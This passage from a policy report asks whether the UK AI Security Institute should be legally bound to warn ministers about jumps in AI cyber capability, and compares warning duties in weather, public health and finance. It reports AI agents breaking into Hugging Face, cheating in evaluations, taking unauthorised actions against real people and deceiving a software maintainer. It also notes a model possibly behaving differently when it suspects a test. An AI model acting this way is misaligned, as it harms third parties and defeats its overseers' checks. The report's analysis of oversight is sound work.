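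The ministers' letter of April 2026 relied on a figure that AISI had revised two months earlier. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that staff estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025. In February 2026 they calculated internally that it had been 4.7 months since late 2024. The public had only the eight-month figure until the ministers' letter, and the institute didn't publish its own new estimate until May.

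So for about two months, anyone planning around the official figure was using a number the testers no longer believed. It isn't clear whether the staff told Kendall in February. The ministers' doubling time of four months also differs from the institute's 4.7, perhaps because the ministers' figure included newer models. Capabilities that double every four months grow eightfold in a year, while those that double every 4.7 months grow slightly less than sixfold.

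The staff had reasons to be careful in February. The estimate was based on few models, and only six of the tasks were eight hours or longer. But the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, far below eight months, whichever single model they left out. They were unsure how much progress had sped up, but had little reason to doubt that it had.

This is the clearest case in which a duty to warn would have changed what somebody had to do. If the institute had been obliged to tell the minister within a week whenever its estimate of the doubling time fell by more than a third, the director would have had to write to Kendall in February, with whatever caveats the staff wanted. The estimate fell from eight months to 4.7, a drop of about 41 percent, and even a fall to five months would have met the condition. Without such a duty, the institute's leaders could decide for themselves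 when the evidence was good enough.

By May the new estimate already looked too slow. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both done much better than either trend implied, and the staff couldn't tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in an emailed comment reposted on longform.social that cyber capabilities were "advancing much faster than we expected", which is close to the definition of a capability jump.

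The May results also came close to the invented water-treatment example. In April, Mythos had failed to take over the institute's second simulated network, which is built around the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. Anthropic then gave the testers a newer version of the same model, which took over that network in 3 of 10 attempts and finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10. UK AISI pointed out that a model's abilities can jump without a new product release. A rule requiring the institute to report only once for each model would have missed this jump.

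The staff published all this with advice to invest in defences, and left detailed guidance to the cyber security centre. They also said that their fitted curve was not a prediction. It could not show how the pace would change, when AI would reach a particular threshold, or how well models would do against defended systems, which are the things a minister most wants to know.

### The Hugging Face breach

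OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach and OpenAI later confirmed responsibility, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models. In both cases, the public learned of the danger from companies. Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that probes models for dangers, told his staff to remember the Hugging Face breach as "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

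It would be unfair to expect an institute to have foreseen that particular attack, which began inside a company's own test. But UK AISI had been working on the general problem. On 23 March it published a way to measure whether AI agents can break out of a sealed test environment, and in April it described how an agent inside one of its own sealed environments had worked out which organisation was running the test (AISI). A careful developer might have taken both as reasons to check its own test environments. However, neither was addressed to a developer whose test was about to fail, and a method for measuring a danger is easy to read as research rather than as a warning.

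On 21 July, after the breach, the institute reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did so in 12.6 percent of tests. The institute defined cheating as doing something forbidden or outside the limits of the task to succeed.

A few days later, UK AISI had a similar incident in its own testing. Between 25 and 28 July, agents it was testing with open internet access took actions aimed at real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran one cyber challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into public software by deceiving the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and the institute found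 no sign of real harm.

The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and the team stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem. The institute made the incident public on 4 August, the same day that another testing organisation disclosed similar behaviour, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By then, the institute had notified GitHub, the platform most affected, and contacted other people the agent had targeted. Seven days from discovery to publication is quick, especially compared with the 29 days OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after recording it. The institute doesn't name a minister among those it told, but someone in the Cabinet Office very likely knew before the public did.

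The institute admitted that its staff had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." By 25 July, the Hugging Face breach and the institute's own finding about cheating were both public, but the people best informed about the danger had not yet changed their own procedures. A duty to warn ministers wouldn't have helped, because the staff themselves needed to act on the warning.

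In August the institute concluded from its own incident and those at OpenAI and Anthropic that harm may come from capable agents inside research environments as well as from people misusing public models. It also thought such behaviour could become more common as models improve, which is a vague warning about the future.

A month later, on 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, asked Narayan what the government made of the Hugging Face breach and which reporting requirements applied to such incidents. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she requested a reply by 18 September. Her question suggests that ministers had not imposed a clear duty on anyone.

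The measures that Narayan announced in October were weaker than they first sounded. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained that they included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Reporting of near misses was still under consideration, and she thought it might fall on the operators of essential services rather than on the companies whose agents had attacked them.

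### Before release or after?

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model at the time, before its release. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs with some safeguards switched off, Astra carried out complete attacks on software that the testers had not authorised it to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still carried out such attacks occasionally after the testers clarified the limits in its instructions. They cautioned that it might have noticed that the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result.

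The institute published these findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI seems to have included some of them in its launch documents, judging from *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had also announced that the model met the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. So customers who read OpenAI's papers could have known about the danger earlier than those who waited for the institute's findings.

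The same thing has happened with other models that the institute tested before release.

| Model | Release or announcement | Institute's published findings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested with the American institute | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 days |
| OpenAI's o1, tested with the American institute | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 13 April 2026 | 6 days |
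| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | About two weeks |

There are good reasons to publish late. The developer can fix a flaw before attackers learn about it, and a developer that expected bad publicity on launch day might stop handing over its models. But findings published late can't warn anyone before release. Any earlier warning has to be private, and outsiders can't tell whether ministers got one.

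In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, one peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Mythos and Fable 5, another Anthropic model, before their launch, including some that could reveal how to make dangerous substances. Anthropic released the models anyway, according to the peer, who asked for a law letting the institute delay such a launch. The minister didn't dispute the account, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She answered that the government had worked with the cyber security centre to advise companies and regulators, and that existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks in their own sectors. The institute had apparently done its job, but she didn't explain whether any minister had known about the flaws in time to contact Anthropic.

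The institute can also lose early access to models altogether. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the American government had tested them. According to The Tribune, UK AISI acknowledged that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In October Narayan said that weeks of talks had secured access to the newest models, and that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Until then, the institute could not have warned anyone about Mythos 5.1, even under the strictest duty to do so.

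### The test that was meant to last

After Mythos, the testers spent five months building a harder test, a simulated company network with much stronger defences and no deliberate way in. They predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

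The result has weaknesses. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards, no human security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Peter Haigh, the cyber security centre's deputy chief technology officer, stressed that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

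He still called the result a significant step up. The day it came out, the centre told organisations that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. Its advice included disconnecting systems that don't need the internet and fixing flaws within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh conceded that none of this advice was new. By then an AI-assisted attack had kept many of Britain's online benefit services offline for five days. Warnings about cyberattacks since April had not been enough to protect the department that runs those services.

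The institute shared the result with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, before he addressed MPs on Monday 30 November, and published it the next day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI had already been selling the model for two weeks, with stricter safeguards than the version the institute had tested. Because the institute tested an early version, its testers may have had some idea of the result before the launch. It is unclear whether Burnham did.

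The institute's forecast was wrong. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Under a trigger tied to the institute's own forecasts, the first successful run would have obliged de Zoete to write to the prime minister that day, without anyone having to decide whether the model was dangerous. A reluctant director could still have argued that the run didn't count because of the set-up error, but would have had to make that argument to somebody.

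### What the American institute published

The American institute's best-known public warning is probably its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The warning was useful to companies and agencies about to adopt DeepSeek. But the models were already free to download, and the warning concerned weak safeguards in a foreign product rather than a sudden rise in what AI can do.

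In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American models in cyber tasks. That month UK AISI also estimated that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier (AISI). The lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

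This gap between closed and open models is more useful for forecasting than most of the institute's test results. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so if the gap held, an open model with similar cyber abilities would arrive between August and November. Nobody could then restrict who used it. An official could use those dates as a rough deadline for strengthening hospital networks, but she would have to work them out herself, and the gap might change again.

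The American institute has sometimes privately warned developers about their own products. In September 2025, OpenAI said the institute's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The fix was good for users, but the warning went to the company, and the product was already on the market.

The institute no longer publishes its evaluations of the newest American models, so outsiders can't tell which of them, if any, alarmed anyone in Washington.

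In the June debate, peers heard that the American government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable 5, reportedly with less than 90 minutes' notice. One peer understood that the reason was security flaws in the model. So some warning reached officials who were willing to act on it, but the peers didn't establish whether it came from the American institute, another agency or a company.

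### Warnings of something still to come

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence for governments and is not an alert. UK AISI's published work mostly has the same purpose. In an April written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) described the institute's role as building an evidence base about AI's risks to inform government decisions. Given that role, its scientists can reasonably report what they measured and leave out predictions.

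The main exception is the letter that the institute's directors sent Burnham in November. According to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, they warned that AI might outrun people's ability to control it and raised the possibility that today's models could build future ones without human involvement. No published test had shown a model doing this, but it could bring the sort of jump that ministers had worried about when they founded the institute in 2023. The directors raised it while ministers still had time to respond.

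Burnham read part of the letter to MPs, called for internationally recognised limits on AI and promised to pursue them when Britain leads the G20 next year. Asked that week about the risk of human extinction, Narayan said he was "incredibly worried". So the letter affected what ministers said in public, but by early December it was too soon to know whether it would change the law or the institute's own instructions.

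The timing of the letter is harder to explain. The institute had known since February that progress was much faster than its published estimate, and since July that its models would break the rules of a test. Burnham only took office that month. The directors may have waited until they had a prime minister who wanted to hear from them, or until the evidence seemed strong enough. No written trigger existed, so they could choose when to send the letter.

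## What must weather, health and financial agencies warn about by law?

UK AISI's directors could choose when to write to Burnham. By contrast, section 58 of Britain's Financial Services Act 2012 requires the Bank of England to tell the Treasury immediately when it thinks a failing bank may need public money. Few warning laws are that strict. Some don't specify what triggers a warning, many set no deadline, and one of Britain's best-known warning services has hardly any legal duty to warn. In general, legislators have written the tightest rules for those who have a reason to keep quiet, such as governments that may lose tourists and trade if they report an epidemic, rather than for forecasters, who lose nothing by announcing a storm.

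### Storm warnings in the United States

Under the U.S. Code's *Duties of Secretary of Commerce* (2024), the Secretary "shall have charge of the forecasting of weather, the issue of storm warnings" and the display of flood signals. Congress wrote the clause in 1890, and it still covers seacoast telegraph lines and temperature reports for cotton growers. According to a note in the Code, the Secretary has delegated the work to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which does it through the National Weather Service.

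The clause makes the Commerce Secretary responsible for storm warnings but sets no trigger, since Congress didn't define a storm. It lists interests that should benefit, such as agriculture and navigation, but no particular recipient. A Secretary who stopped issuing storm warnings altogether would plainly be breaking the law, but a violation would be much harder to show if the warnings were only an hour late.

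The National Weather Service warns people every day anyway, using thresholds it sets itself. It issues a severe thunderstorm warning when it expects winds of at least 58 miles per hour or hail at least an inch across. It raised the hail threshold to an inch nationwide in 2010 without needing a vote in Congress. Legislators can therefore give an agency the job of warning and leave the science to its staff, as long as the staff want to do the job.

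The same Secretary oversees CAISSI, so Howard Lutnick has a statutory responsibility for warnings about storms and none for warnings about AI.

The Stafford Act, the main American law on disaster relief, has a broader clause, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Disaster warnings* (2020). It requires the President to ensure that the appropriate federal agencies "are prepared to issue warnings of disasters to State and local officials." He must also direct agencies to give states and local governments technical help so that people get timely and effective warnings. The clause allows, but does not require, him to use the civil defence communications system to warn officials and the public.

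So the President has a duty to get agencies ready to warn, but the clause doesn't oblige anyone to issue a particular warning. One advantage of requiring readiness is that an auditor can check it before any danger arises, by asking who would call the governor and whether the phone number works, while a duty to warn can't be checked until there is a danger to warn about. The United States Geological Survey, a science agency, relies on this clause for its warnings about earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and landslides.

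### The Met Office

Britain's national weather service, the Met Office, warns the public and emergency responders through a single service. According to Clements (2025) in *Met Office Weather Warnings*, the service operates day and night all year, covers eight types of weather, and can warn people up to seven days ahead. Since 2011, forecasters have based the warnings on the weather's likely effects on people, using a colour-coded risk matrix.

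Forecasters place each threat on a matrix by how likely it is and how much harm it could do, then issue a yellow, amber or red warning. A yellow warning can mean that minor disruption is likely or that severe disruption is possible but unlikely. Forecasters can therefore warn people about a serious danger that probably won't happen.

In May 2025 the Met Office (2025) agreed a framework document with the science department, DSIT, that makes the Met Office responsible for delivering the warning service. But the two parties stated that the document conveys no legal powers or responsibilities. The 1996 order that set up the Met Office's finances gives its purpose as providing weather and climate services to the department and other customers, and doesn't mention warnings. A group of public-sector users, with an independent chair, acts as the formal customer for the public service and helps define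 what it should include.

The framework document also lists the Met Office's statutory duties and treaty obligations. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main British law on emergencies, requires the Met Office to cooperate with other emergency bodies and share information about extreme weather. The only clear duty to warn comes from the international convention on safety at sea, which obliges the Met Office to issue forecasts and warnings for shipping. The Met Office warns people on land because ministers have asked it to and pay for the service.

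Ministers gave the Met Office its main tasks in a policy document that they can rewrite, as they did for UK AISI. Unlike UK AISI's document, the Met Office's specifically includes a warning service, and Met Office staff have a published scale for deciding when to issue a warning.

The Met Office and the institute no longer appear to share a department. The Met Office came under DSIT in 2023, and the same secretary of state was responsible for both until the institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. Science policy went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the Met Office probably went with it, though the Cabinet Office didn't mention the Met Office in its account of DSIT's break-up.

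### Britain's local responders

The Civil Contingencies Act puts a stronger duty on Category 1 responders, the bodies at the front line of an emergency, such as councils, police forces, and fire and ambulance services. They must maintain arrangements to warn, inform and advise the public if an emergency is likely or has happened. The UK government (2022) lists this alongside their duties to assess risks and write emergency plans.

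The duty applies only to emergencies that would seriously obstruct the responder's normal work, or that it would want to act on but couldn't without moving staff or finding more resources. A council therefore doesn't have to prepare warnings about every danger its residents might face.

Parliament, like Congress in the Stafford Act, required responders to have arrangements but didn't say outright that they must use them. A council that bought a text-alert system and then sent nothing as the river rose could claim that it had complied. Its critics could reply that Parliament asked for arrangements "to warn the public", and that a system nobody is willing to use hardly counts as such an arrangement. The critics have the better argument, but a clause that told councils to warn people would have avoided the dispute. A minister or another responder can go to court against a body that neglects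 its duties.

*The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (Contingency Planning) Regulations 2005* require responders to take account of their emergency plans when they prepare warnings. Responders can make arrangements for one particular emergency, one type or several. They must also take account of the Met Office's arrangements for warning the public, and of the importance of not alarming people unnecessarily. The duty to consider the Met Office's arrangements gives its warnings some legal weight, even though no statute requires it to issue them.

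### Epidemics: the 24-hour rule

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event in its territory that might become an international health emergency. Under Article 6, the government must do this within 24 hours of assessing the event, through a national office that the WHO must be able to reach at any time.

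Officials don't have to decide whether the event *is* an emergency, which is a judgement for the WHO's director-general. They use a decision tool, printed as an annex to the regulations, with four questions:

1. Is the event's impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

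If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify. Whatever the answers, it must report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, or any new subtype of human influenza.

Suppose a hospital in a port city admits nine people with severe pneumonia. Tests find no known virus, and two of the patients are nurses who treated the others. The impact looks serious and the cause is unknown, so the answers to the first two questions are yes. The government has to notify the WHO even if it has no evidence that the disease has left the city. It can't wait for a laboratory to identify the virus, because none of the tool's questions depends on knowing what the disease is. That makes the tool a good model for a trigger that has to cover something nobody has seen before.

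The rule's weakness is that the 24 hours run from the assessment rather than from the first patient. Another annex expects national officials to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so the WHO might receive notice about three days after a report reaches the capital. A government that wanted more time could delay starting or finishing its assessment. The director in the invented water-treatment example could likewise argue over when her institute had "found" something.

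The regulations also make it harder for a government to hide an outbreak, because others can report it. The WHO can consider reports from sources such as journalists, scientists or foreign governments, and ask the country concerned to verify them. That country must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours. Other governments must also tell the WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, when they find evidence of a risk abroad that could spread disease across borders, such as a traveller who was infected there.

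WHO members amended the regulations in June 2024, effective September 2025. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency," a higher level of alarm, when a disease is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems. The amendments also created a committee to help governments comply, but it cannot punish them. The 24-hour rule stayed the same. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, so it is bound by the older text at most.

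A government can notify the WHO only if its own doctors report to it. In England, a doctor who suspects that a patient has a listed disease must notify the local authority in writing within three days, and by phone as soon as practicable if the case is urgent. The doctor doesn't have to wait for a test.

### The EU's health alerts

EU governments have a further duty, under Regulation 2022/2371 on serious cross-border threats to health. They adopted it in November 2022, after the Covid-19 pandemic had exposed weaknesses in the previous law. National health authorities must post an alert on the Early Warning and Response System, a secure network that connects them with each other and the European Commission, when a threat meets all three of these conditions:

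- It is unusual or unexpected for the place and time, or it causes or may cause serious illness or many deaths, or it is growing fast, or it may exceed a country's ability to respond.
- It affects or may affect more than one member state.
- It requires or may require a coordinated EU response.

The law covers threats that may affect other countries, so a health official in Lisbon can't hold back an alert just because the disease has not yet reached Spain. It also covers chemical and environmental threats, and threats of unknown origin, so officials don't have to know what is making people ill before they report it.

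When an EU government notifies the WHO under Article 6, it must alert the other EU countries at the same time or earlier. Commission rules from 2017, written for the law that the regulation replaced, also gave authorities 24 hours, counted from when they first learned of a threat. This was stricter than the WHO's deadline, which starts only after authorities have assessed the event.

The regulation also requires the Commission to post an alert, which every government sees, if its own staff learn of a threat that meets the conditions. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission can close a scientists' alert about a dangerous model without a clear duty to tell any government.

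### Risks to the financial system

The EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010, after the financial crisis, to watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole. Its members are mainly central bank governors and financial regulators, and the president of the European Central Bank chairs it. The board cannot change the rules for banks, but the regulation that created it says that when it identifies significant risks, it "shall provide warnings" and, where appropriate, recommend remedies.

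The board decides which risks are significant by a simple majority of the voting members present. That is easier to reach than the majority the AI Act's scientific panel needs, because absent panel members normally count against an alert. The board needs two-thirds of the votes cast to issue a recommendation or publish a warning, so it can warn officials privately with less agreement. It can address warnings to the EU, individual governments or regulators. If it thinks a financial emergency may arise, its tasks also include sending a confidential warning to the Council, where member states' ministers meet.

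Under the "act or explain" rule, recipients of the board's recommendations must report what they have done in response and adequately justify any inaction. If the board thinks the justification is poor, it tells the Council. A plain warning requires no reply, so a finance minister can do nothing without having to explain why. The board can require a reply by attaching a recommendation, if it wins the larger vote that recommendations need.

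In the United States, the Treasury Secretary chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which also includes the heads of the main financial regulators. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the council must report to Congress every year on several subjects, including "potential emerging threats to the financial stability of the United States", and the Treasury Secretary must then testify. Like the yearly report that Biden's memorandum required from the American institute, this report is due on a fixed schedule rather than when a threat appears.

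Congress also requires every voting member to send it a signed statement with each report. The statement must say either that the member believes the government and the private sector are taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability, or what else the member thinks needs to be done. A member who privately expects a crash therefore has to disagree with an optimistic report in writing or sign a statement she thinks is false.

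The council can also recommend tighter rules for a financial activity to the agency that regulates it. The agency must then adopt those rules, or similar ones that the council accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it won't.

### Section 58: when the Bank of England must tell the Treasury

Section 58, in force since April 2013, is the closest British law comes to requiring an expert body to alert a minister. Parliament passed it after the 2007–08 financial crisis, when the Treasury, the Bank of England and a separate regulator had shared responsibility for the banking system.

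Under the *Financial Services Act 2012* (2012), the Bank must notify the Treasury immediately when it appears to the Bank that there is a "material risk" of any of these situations arising:

- The Treasury or a secretary of state might reasonably be expected to think it right to give financial help to a bank or other financial institution.
- The authorities might reasonably be expected to use their legal powers over failing institutions, and the Treasury to spend money in connection with that.
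- The scheme that compensates customers of failed firms might reasonably be expected to ask for a government loan or other Treasury help.

Under this wording, the Bank must predict what ministers might want to do, regardless of its own advice. A governor who believes that a reckless bank should collapse must still notify the Treasury if a reasonable chancellor might want to save it. The Bank therefore can't rule out a rescue by staying silent until it is too late to arrange one.

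A hypothetical bank run shows when the duty begins. A bank has £8 billion that it can pay out quickly, and on Tuesday its customers withdraw £2.4 billion. At that rate, it will run out of money on Friday. Bank of England officials think there is a 70 percent chance that a rival will buy the bank on Thursday, in which case it will need no public money. There is still a 30 percent chance that the Treasury will have to consider a rescue, and most people would call that risk material. The Bank of England should therefore notify the Treasury on Tuesday evening, even though it expects the problem to go away.

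The Act requires the Treasury, the Bank and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, to set out in a memorandum what they regard as a material risk, publish it and lay it before Parliament. The Act itself doesn't give a percentage. Under the current version, HM Treasury's *Memorandum of Understanding on financial crisis management* (2025), the Bank is to consider the nature and probability of the risk. It must not consider the amount of money involved, because any decision to spend public funds belongs to the Treasury. The memorandum is vague about how probable a risk must be to count as material. But outsiders can read it, and the three bodies can revise it without asking Parliament to amend the Act, as they did when they replaced the 2017 version.

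The notification itself can be brief. The Bank must give a "general indication" of the problem and give or confirm it in writing, so an official could phone the Treasury and send a letter afterwards. Under the memorandum, the Bank must later explain how the risk could turn into a real cost and what might reduce it, on a timetable agreed with the Treasury. It must also notify the Treasury if the circumstances change substantially. When it thinks the risk has ended, it must consult the Treasury before notifying it of that, so it can't declare the risk over on its own to escape pressure from ministers.

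The Act requires the Bank to notify "immediately," but the memorandum allows it to do so "as soon as reasonably practicable." A memorandum can't override an Act, so the stricter wording should apply. Even so, a Bank official who wanted one more day to find a buyer would probably cite the memorandum.

The Bank might well want to delay a notification, because it guards its independence and each notification puts some of that at risk. Once the Bank has sent one, the Treasury can direct it to take certain actions if that is necessary to resolve or reduce a serious threat to the financial system. For example, the Treasury could order the Bank to make an emergency loan to an institution that the Bank considers insolvent. Leaving the timing of notifications to the Bank's discretion would therefore have been a poor safeguard.

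Under the Act, the Treasury must consult the Bank before giving a direction, and must then lay the direction before Parliament unless publication would be against the public interest. If the Treasury needs to keep the operation secret, the memorandum requires the chancellor to tell the chairs of two parliamentary committees about the direction in confidence. Neither the Act nor the memorandum entitles them to a copy of the original warning.

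Section 58 covers only risks to public money. A fall in share prices could ruin many pensioners without requiring the Treasury to rescue anyone, and the duty would not apply. The memorandum between the Treasury and the Bank fills some of this gap. Their officials meet regularly, and the Bank must use those meetings to tell the Treasury about every firm it supervises that faces heightened risks, even if public funds aren't yet at risk. The Treasury can also ask the Bank to assess whether a problem the Treasury has spotted needs a notification. In most cases, then, the Treasury should have heard about a troubled bank before the formal notice arrives.

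These sections of the Act set no fine and create no criminal offence for late notification. If the Bank gave no notification, the chancellor and Parliament would have to hold the governor to account.

The table applies the five tests to each duty. "None stated" in the last column means the text sets no penalty of its own.

| Duty | Who must act | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
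|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm warnings, 15 U.S.C. 313 | US Commerce Secretary, through the National Weather Service | None in the statute; the service sets thresholds | None named | None | None stated |
| Disaster warnings, Stafford Act | US President | None; agencies must always be ready | State and local officials | None | None stated |
| Weather warnings on land | Met Office, under a framework document and not a statute | Likelihood and impact on a risk matrix | Public and emergency responders | None | None stated |
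| Warnings for shipping, safety at sea convention | Met Office, for the British government | Dangerous weather at sea | Ships | None fixed | None stated |
| Public warnings, Civil Contingencies Act | Local responders in Britain | An emergency that is likely or has happened, and would strain the responder | The public | None | A minister or another responder can go to court |
| International Health Regulations, Article 6 | National governments | Two yes answers in the decision tool, or a listed disease | WHO | 24 hours after assessment | None stated |
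| EU health alerts, Regulation 2022/2371 | National health authorities and the Commission | A serious threat that may affect several countries and need a joint response | All member states and the Commission | No later than the notice to the WHO; 24 hours under the 2017 rules | None stated, though the Commission can take a government to court |
| European Systemic Risk Board warnings | The board | Risks that the board judges significant | The EU, governments or regulators | None | None stated |
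| Financial Stability Oversight Council reports | The council and each voting member | The calendar | US Congress | Yearly | None stated |
| Section 58, Financial Services Act 2012 | Bank of England | A material risk that public money may be needed | The Treasury | Immediately | None stated |

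## Have those duties worked, and would they fit AI?

Weather services, health ministries and financial authorities have worked under warning laws long enough for researchers to measure the results. Most warnings go out, many of them in time. But the laws account for little of the warnings' accuracy, and recipients often do less than the issuers hoped. Warning about AI would be harder than warning about storms, partly because it is difficult to check afterwards whether a warning about a model was right.

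### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings provide the best evidence. American forecasters issue about 2,900 a year, according to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes*, and check them against spotters' reports and damage surveys. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, analysed the records from 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes that the service warned people about before touchdown rose from 26 percent in 1986 to 70 percent by 2011. The storm-warning clause dates from 1890, so it can't explain the improvement, which Brooks and Correia partly credit to a new radar network in the 1990s. When forecasters did warn in advance, the average notice stayed at about 19 minutes, so they were warning of more tornadoes without giving people more time.

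The share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about then fell to 50 percent by 2016. Forecasters seem to have started requiring more evidence before issuing a warning, after officials called for fewer false alarms following the 2011 tornado that killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri. Tornadoes had not become harder to predict, and forecasters had not become less skilful. About three-quarters of warnings were false alarms at the time. Brooks and Correia calculate that, at that level, cutting the false-alarm rate by one percentage point lowers the detection rate by about two points. Most of the tornadoes that forecasters stopped catching were weak. Still, the agency's staff had made their threshold for warning stricter across the whole country, although Congress had not changed their legal duty to warn.

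*Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) compared the service's results with its official targets. The service aims to detect at least 72 percent of tornadoes, give an average of 13 minutes' notice, and keep false alarms to no more than 71 percent of warnings. It met the false-alarm target in nine of the twelve years examined, but it has missed the detection and notice targets since 2011. It did meet the 13-minute target for the most violent 3 percent of tornadoes.

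They also found that the service had been describing its lead times wrongly. In December 2022 a tornado in the Dallas–Fort Worth region stayed on the ground for 16 minutes. Forecasters issued a warning seven minutes after it touched down, so people at the start of its path had no notice. The official lead time was 2.65 minutes because the service averages the notice over every minute of a tornado's life, but its public definition described the time between the warning and the tornado. An AI institute that graded its own warnings could unintentionally mislead ministers in the same way.

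False alarms may lead to deaths as well as wasted time. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used a regression on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare places with different false-alarm rates, holding other factors constant. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 percent more people and injured between 14 and 32 percent more. This is probably because people stop sheltering after several false alarms.

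Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, looked for that change in behaviour and didn't find it. They surveyed about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States in 2016 and compared their answers with their counties' false-alarm rates. The rate did not predict whether people had taken shelter or other precautions. Most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. But an earlier survey of 804 people, which Lim and colleagues discuss, found that the local rate predicted what people did.

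Surveys rely on people's memories of what they did, and they leave out those who died. Casualty figures include the dead, but places with many false alarms may differ in ways the regression missed. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) argues that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective at prompting people to act, and that agencies can limit the damage by being open about their mistakes. False alarms seem more likely than not to have a harmful effect, though its size is uncertain.

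Even harmless false alarms use up people's time. Sutter and Erickson (2010), in *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, estimated that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. Forecasters warned whole counties then, but since 2007 they have warned only the area in the storm's likely path.

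### Outbreak reports

Routine reporting of disease within a country can work well. In the Netherlands, hospitals must tell the regional health service about cases of meningococcal disease, which can kill within hours. *Evaluation of the surveillance system for invasive meningococcal disease (IMD)* covers 1,818 cases from 2004 to 2016. The health service learned of 86 percent of them within one working day, and this share rose from 83 percent in the early years to 93 percent after 2013. Staff recorded a reason for 65 of the late reports. In 23 of those cases the hospital had forgotten to report, and in 12 the first laboratory tests had come back negative.

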